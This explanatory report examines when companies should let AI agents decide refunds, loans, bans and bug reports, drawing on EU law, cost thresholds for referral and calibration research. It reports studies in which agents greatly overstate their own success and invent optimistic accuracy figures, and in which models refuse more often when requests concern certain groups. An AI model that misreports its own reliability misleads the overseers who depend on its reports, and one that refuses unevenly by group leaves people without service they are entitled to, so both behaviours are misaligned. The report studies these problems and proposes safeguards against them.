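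The EU's Court of Justice extended legal protection against automated decisions to credit scoring in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an employee make the final decision therefore makes little legal difference if a low score almost always leads to refusal. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it did not settle how the law treats a recommendation from a lender's own agent. To show that its employees really decide, a lender would need records of when and why they departed from the agent's advice.

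In February 2025, the court ruled on a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

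A reviewer who needs to know what actually led to an agent's decision cannot rely on the agent's rationale alone. She would need to test the agent on altered copies of the file.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A lender that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bankers in Gaudeul's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a warning, so awareness of bias may do little by itself.

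These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The GDPR applies in the meantime.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain for at least six months after the platform removes their content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The smallest companies are exempt. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. The wording seems to allow a model to collect evidence and draft a reply, but a platform would break the rule if it let a model reject a complaint without any staff involvement. The reviewer therefore needs to see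 the disputed content and the user's argument, and to be able to restore the account.

This rule does not cover an ordinary online shop that closes a customer's account over refund claims. The customer with six refunds would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and first show that losing the account affected her significantly.

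## Choosing which decisions an agent may make

European law restricts some fully automated decisions, but companies still choose which refunds, bug reports and loans an agent may decide. The choice depends partly on the agent's accuracy, but also on who is responsible for its mistakes and who listens to the people it decides against.

### Three views of the agent's role

One view is that agents should decide wherever they measurably beat staff, which requires a measured error rate for both. The best argument for this view is that staff make mistakes too. If staff wrongly ban 20 of every 1,000 customers they investigate and an agent would wrongly ban 10, keeping the staff means ten more people wrongly lose their accounts. Meta's plan to hand over enforcement work once AI consistently outperforms its current methods comes close to this view, but Meta has published no error rates for bans. A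 lender can't observe its error rate for the loans it refuses.

Another view is that the agent should prepare the file and leave the decision to a person or another system. *CredWise* (2026) describes a design for credit-risk assessment that assembles a risk prediction, passages from the lending policy and explanations, and keeps them separate so that a human reviewer can inspect each one before deciding. A lender could instead pass the extracted facts to a rules engine or a scoring model. Either would treat identical inputs alike, and the lender could validate it against repayments.

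Some evidence suggests that agents do well when they only check facts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that checks court files, mostly from debt buyers, before a court rules against a defendant who has not responded. When researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names suggesting different races and genders, average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between groups. The researchers think factual questions, answered with cited quotes, leave less room for bias. Even so, whoever establishes the facts can determine the outcome. A scoring model would not have detected that the agent had left a sister's $6,000 out of an applicant's funds.

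The third view is that a person should make any decision that seriously affects someone. Its supporters give two reasons, and better models could address only one of them.

### Accuracy, accountability and a hearing

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) argues for putting people first in content moderation because the models it tested were poor at detecting subtle hate speech and implicit bias. A model that detected them well would weaken this argument, but not the one Legal 500 makes about lending. Legal 500 argues that a credit file is supposed to show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, and that AI can organise the facts but cannot supply that understanding.

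*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that a portfolio manager who signs off on an investment can face an enforcement action or a legal claim, while the model that did the research faces neither. *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* (Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues, 2026) cites the same concern about code review, that a language model cannot bear responsibility for what it approves.

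A company can be held responsible for a decision that no employee made. A court can hold a lender liable for an unlawful refusal whether a clerk or an agent issued it. Green argues that putting an employee's name on every file may make accountability worse if she takes the blame for a system that her managers chose. It is better to make one manager responsible for the agent's error rate and give her the power to switch the agent off. She should be able to answer the questions that Legal 500 suggests, including whether staff can override the tool, whether the bank tracks those overrides and what happens when the tool is wrong.

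The right to be heard is harder to satisfy without a person. An accurate agent could take account of the freelance translator's explanation for a poor month. It could also let everyone explain at length, which is more than users get when a platform rejects their appeals within minutes. But a customer may accept the facts and object to the rule, such as the shop's policy of counting lost parcels as a sign of abuse. Someone with authority over the policy has to hear that objection, however accurate the agent is. People may also reasonably want another person to consider their case before they lose a home loan or a business account, even if the outcome would be the same.

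### The cost of sanctioning, waiting or asking a person

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to sanction a customer, and p is the probability that she is an abuser. A wrong sanction costs C1 and a missed abuser costs C2. The expected costs are:

sanction: (1 − p) × C1

leave her alone: p × C2

Sanctioning a user has a lower expected cost than not sanctioning them only if p > C1 / (C1 + C2), where p is the probability that the user is an abuser, C1 is the cost of a wrong sanction, and C2 is the cost of missing an abuser. If C1 is €500 and C2 is €50, the threshold is 500/550, or about 90.9%. An agent that is 90% sure a user is an abuser should therefore not sanction them.

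The company can also refer the case to a person. Suppose a review costs €8 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, whether the customer is honest or not. At p = 90%, the expected cost of a referral is 8 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500), or €12.75.

| Response | Expected cost if p is 90% | Expected cost if p is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | €50 | €150 |
| Leave her alone | €45 | €35 |
| Refer to a person | €12.75 | €17.25 |

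Referral has the lowest expected loss in both columns. With these losses, that holds for any probability between about 46% and 98%, so the agent should sanction on its own only when it is almost certain.

The rule can fail when the agent is overconfident. If the agent reports 98% confidence, the company expects a sanction to cost €10 and lets the agent impose it. If the true probability is 70%, the expected cost is €150, nearly nine times that of a referral. Over 1,000 such cases, the company would sanction 300 honest customers instead of the 20 it expected.

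*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for referral, assuming the reviewer is always right. An agent should refer a case when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points in effect applies a threshold of 65%.

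These rules take the costs as given, but a company has reason to set C1, the cost of a wrong sanction, too low. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a moderation error from the business a company loses when customers leave. That figure would miss most of the harm to a wrongly banned user. If the shop set C1 at €50, counting only its own losses, the basic threshold would fall from 90.9% to 50%.

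The cost of a review may not stay at €8 either. Legal 500 warns that when there are more alerts about borrowers than staff can read, managers may start to disregard serious ones. An agent that refers too many cases could have the same effect on its reviewers.

### Whether to believe an agent's stated confidence

The best models can estimate their own accuracy about as well as a person on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. It graded these estimates with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

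Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better, and a human volunteer with one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models in the test. Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, and one volunteer is a weak benchmark. The questions also had definite answers, unlike judgement calls.

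Sánchez's experiment is closer to a loan agent's work. Models searched folders of synthetic finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When the folder included irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. On its most confident answers, its confidence averaged 93.5% and 88.9% were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

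Agents can also greatly overestimate how often their work succeeds. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs, then asked a second agent based on the same model how likely each repair was to succeed.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
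| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models also overrated repairs by other companies' models, so favouring their own work does not explain their overconfidence. Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so the instruction did not help it tell them apart. These results concern repairing bugs, which is a different task from deciding whether a bug exists.

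An overconfident model can still help rank cases. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents' confidence scores help to rank cases but do not work as probabilities without recalibration. A lender could therefore use the scores to choose which files people read first, even if a score of 95% does not mean the model is right 95% of the time.

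Longer reasoning does not reliably improve a model's calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on logic questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 34 to 47 percentage points after the model worked out its answers. In Bachar and colleagues' moderation tests, written reasoning also made the models more confident and worsened their calibration. By contrast, GPT-5 had better Brier scores in *ConfidenceBench* with standard or high reasoning effort than with low effort.

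### Estimating confidence from past decisions

A company can instead use its agent's record to estimate how reliable the agent is. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does this in medicine. A model judges whether a change of drugs counts as a new line of treatment, and its confidence score depends on how often clinicians have overturned its judgments on similar changes. If a shop used this method and its reviewers had overturned 15 of the agent's last 100 accusations about missing parcels, it would treat the next one as about 85% reliable, whatever confidence the agent stated. Any mistakes the reviewers made would carry over into the estimate.

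Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong. The predictor used the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and any sign that it found the case inconclusive. On one set of texts, the method cut the combined cost of errors and reviews for GPT-4o mini to $38, compared with $132 for the best simpler method, and more than halved the number of referrals. On short videos, it saved little or nothing for some models. The language models were older, and most of the researchers work for a company, Zefr.

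Their system also distinguishes two reasons for doubt. It sends cases with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and prompts the company to revise its policy when the policy does not cover a case. For the translator, this would separate a missing bank statement from the lender's failure to define "stable income", which more time reviewing the file would not resolve.

To choose a referral threshold, a company needs past cases that it did not use to adjust the agent. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines two quantities to calculate from them:

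coverage = cases the agent decides itself / all cases

risk = wrong decisions among those cases / cases the agent decides itself

Suppose the agent, with a threshold of 90%, decides 700 of 1,000 past cases itself and gets 35 of them wrong. Its coverage is 70% and its risk is 5%. If the company can accept a risk of only 1%, it has to raise the threshold and refer more cases. The true risk may be higher than the risk in the sample, so the company should use a cautious upper estimate. For loans, the past cases also need to include some refused applicants whose outcomes the lender knows.

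Training may eventually make agents' stated confidence more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents when their stated confidence matched how their tasks turned out, and they became better at recognising early which tasks they would fail. The positive results came from small models in two text-based environments.

### Whether agents refer the right cases

An agent with reasonable confidence estimates may still refer too many cases or too few. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on several tasks, including loan applications and potentially toxic comments. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or refer when that accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was about 91%. A lender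 that switched between these two models could therefore change how many applicants reach a person without changing its policy.

When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the researchers used each model's referrals to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but that average hid large errors in both directions. Its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment. Accuracy here means agreement with past human decisions, which were treated as the correct answers.

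Instructions can help. When the prompt stated that an error was four times as bad as a referral and the model had more time to reason, GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. After training on worked examples, a small Qwen model chose almost perfectly if the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without that figure, which the translator's file would not include, the model made up an optimistic one and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time with the same weighting of errors and referrals.

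In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%. It also gave its own confidence too little weight when researchers gave it a threshold to apply. A company can avoid this by having ordinary software compare the model's confidence score with the threshold. More capable models are not necessarily more willing to decline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study in which training models to reason could make them worse at declining questions they could not answer.

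### Who has to wait for a person

Referral can burden some groups more than others. Suppose an agent refers 10% of one group's qualified applicants and 20% of another's, and the lender eventually approves all of them. Comparing approval rates will show no difference, although qualified applicants in the second group wait twice as often and may lose the house they hoped to buy.

There is little direct evidence on whether a person's group affects how often a model refers a case to a human reviewer. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models refused harmful requests more often when the requests concerned certain marginalised groups, such as transgender people. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), models declined to rate physical descriptions significantly more often when the question concerned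 non-binary people. Claude 3 Opus left loan prompts unanswered more often when they described Black applicants. These studies show that a person's group can affect whether a model answers, but none of them measured referral to a human reviewer.

A lender should therefore compare referral rates and waiting times across groups, among applicants it later approves. If an agent makes more mistakes on one group's documents, referring more of that group's files may protect its members, so equal referral rates are not always the right goal. The lender then needs enough reviewers to keep the wait short, and should fix the agent's reading errors.

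### Six conditions for letting an agent decide

A company has good grounds for letting an agent make a decision when all of these conditions hold:

- Someone can check the decision against a written rule or an established fact.
- Wrong decisions come to light, through later events or random checks.
- The company can reverse the decision.
- A mistake can do only limited harm.
- The agent decides the same way when someone repeats or rewords the case.
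- A person with authority to change the outcome hears appeals promptly.

Gabani's proposed checklist for fraud systems covers more technical matters, including response time, cost per decision, the decision threshold and resistance to attack. A company needs these too, but a system could meet every requirement on the list and still give a wrongly accused customer no way to appeal. Gabani lists appeals among the least developed areas of the research.

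The first four conditions depend mainly on the decision itself. The table applies them to two decisions in each setting.

| Decision | Can someone check it? | Do errors come to light? | Can the company reverse it? | Is the harm limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a €500 overdraft for a customer who meets every written limit | Yes | Yes, when she misses payments | Partly, by stopping further borrowing | Yes |
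| Refuse the translator because her income is not "stable" | Not if the policy leaves "stable" undefined | Rarely | Only if she still needs the loan | No |
| Label a bug report as a duplicate | Yes, by comparing the two reports | Usually, if the reporter can object | Yes | Yes, if the original report stays open |
| Close a security report as invalid | Sometimes | Perhaps only after an attack | Not once an attack has happened | No |
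| Ask the customer with six refunds for a photo with her next claim | Yes, if a written rule says when to ask | Yes, when she sends the photo | Yes | Yes |
| Ban an established account over a slur the user may have reclaimed | Often not | Mainly through appeals | Partly, but the user may have lost income | No |

The bank can let an agent approve the overdraft because it can observe the mistakes and has capped its loss. The agent should approve customers who meet the limits and refer everyone else, since it is allowed only to approve. If the limits fully determine the decision, a rules engine can make it once the agent has read the documents. The agent should not be allowed to refuse the translator, however good its reasons, because no later event would show whether she would have repaid.

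Finding duplicate bug reports is a good task for an agent, with some safeguards. Two reports can describe crashes that look the same but have different causes, so the agent should link them and let the reporter object. An agent can also help with security reports by reproducing the failure or moving urgent reports up the queue, but a person should decide whether to close them. If the agent wrongly dismisses a vulnerability, reopening the report will not help users whose data an attacker has already taken.

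The shop can let an agent make the photo request, which meets all four conditions. Banning an account over a reclaimed slur is at the other extreme. Some groups use slurs among themselves in a friendly or defiant way, and a moderator has to recognise this. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested moderation models on three such slurs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The models' agreement with people ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was below zero for nearly every model. Results varied widely between models, so a user's treatment could depend on which one the platform uses.

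Stability and appeals depend on the agent and the company, so even a decision that passes the first four conditions needs testing. A company should test the agent on repeated and reworded copies of a sample of overdraft applications before letting it approve them. If the only way to appeal is to send the case back to the same agent, the company should not yet delegate adverse decisions.

### Introducing an agent in stages

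A company can delegate decisions to an agent in stages. In the first stage, the agent decides the same cases as staff, but the staff handling them don't see its answers and its actions have no effect. The company can then compare the decisions, have someone review the disagreements without knowing which decisions were the agent's, and set a threshold for referring cases to staff. The test should cover the complete workflow, including simulated payments and account changes, because an agent may ask for guidance less often when it can act.

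A silent test still cannot show whether applicants whom staff refuse would have repaid. It also cannot show how customers will respond to the agent, for instance by rewording their refund claims.

In the second stage, the agent makes only favourable decisions. It approves small loans within written limits, accepts bug reports into the developers' queue and pays minor refunds, and refers everything else. The company then bears the loss from most errors and can limit it by capping the amounts. Some errors, such as paying a false claim, will stay hidden, so random checks are still necessary.

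This stage creates a new risk that reviewers who see only cases the agent declined to approve will begin to treat a referral as evidence against the applicant. To reduce this risk, the company can mix in some cases that the agent would have approved and withhold the reason for each referral at first, as in a blind second decision.

An agent should take on limited adverse decisions last. A shop might let the agent refuse refunds below €20 when a written rule settles the claim, tell each customer how to reach a person, and check a random sample of refusals. The shop should add one type of decision at a time, because good results on late claims do not show that the agent can recognise a false claim about a missing parcel.

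The company should decide before each stage what will make it stop. Suppose it accepts wrong refusals at a rate of 2% and checks 200 random refusals a week. It expects about four errors, so it could pause the agent whenever it finds nine or more. At a true rate of 2%, that would happen in about one week in 50. If the rate rose to 5%, the company would notice in about two weeks out of three. Other triggers could include:

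- a single serious sanction that took effect without a required human review;
- a sudden change in the share of cases the agent refers, or a gap in referrals between groups;
- more changed decisions when someone repeats or rewords a case;
- a backlog that prevents people from hearing appeals on time.

The company should return the agent to silent running whenever the model, prompt or policy changes. It also has to keep enough trained staff to take over the agent's cases. Otherwise it may be unable to stop the agent when a trigger for stopping is reached.
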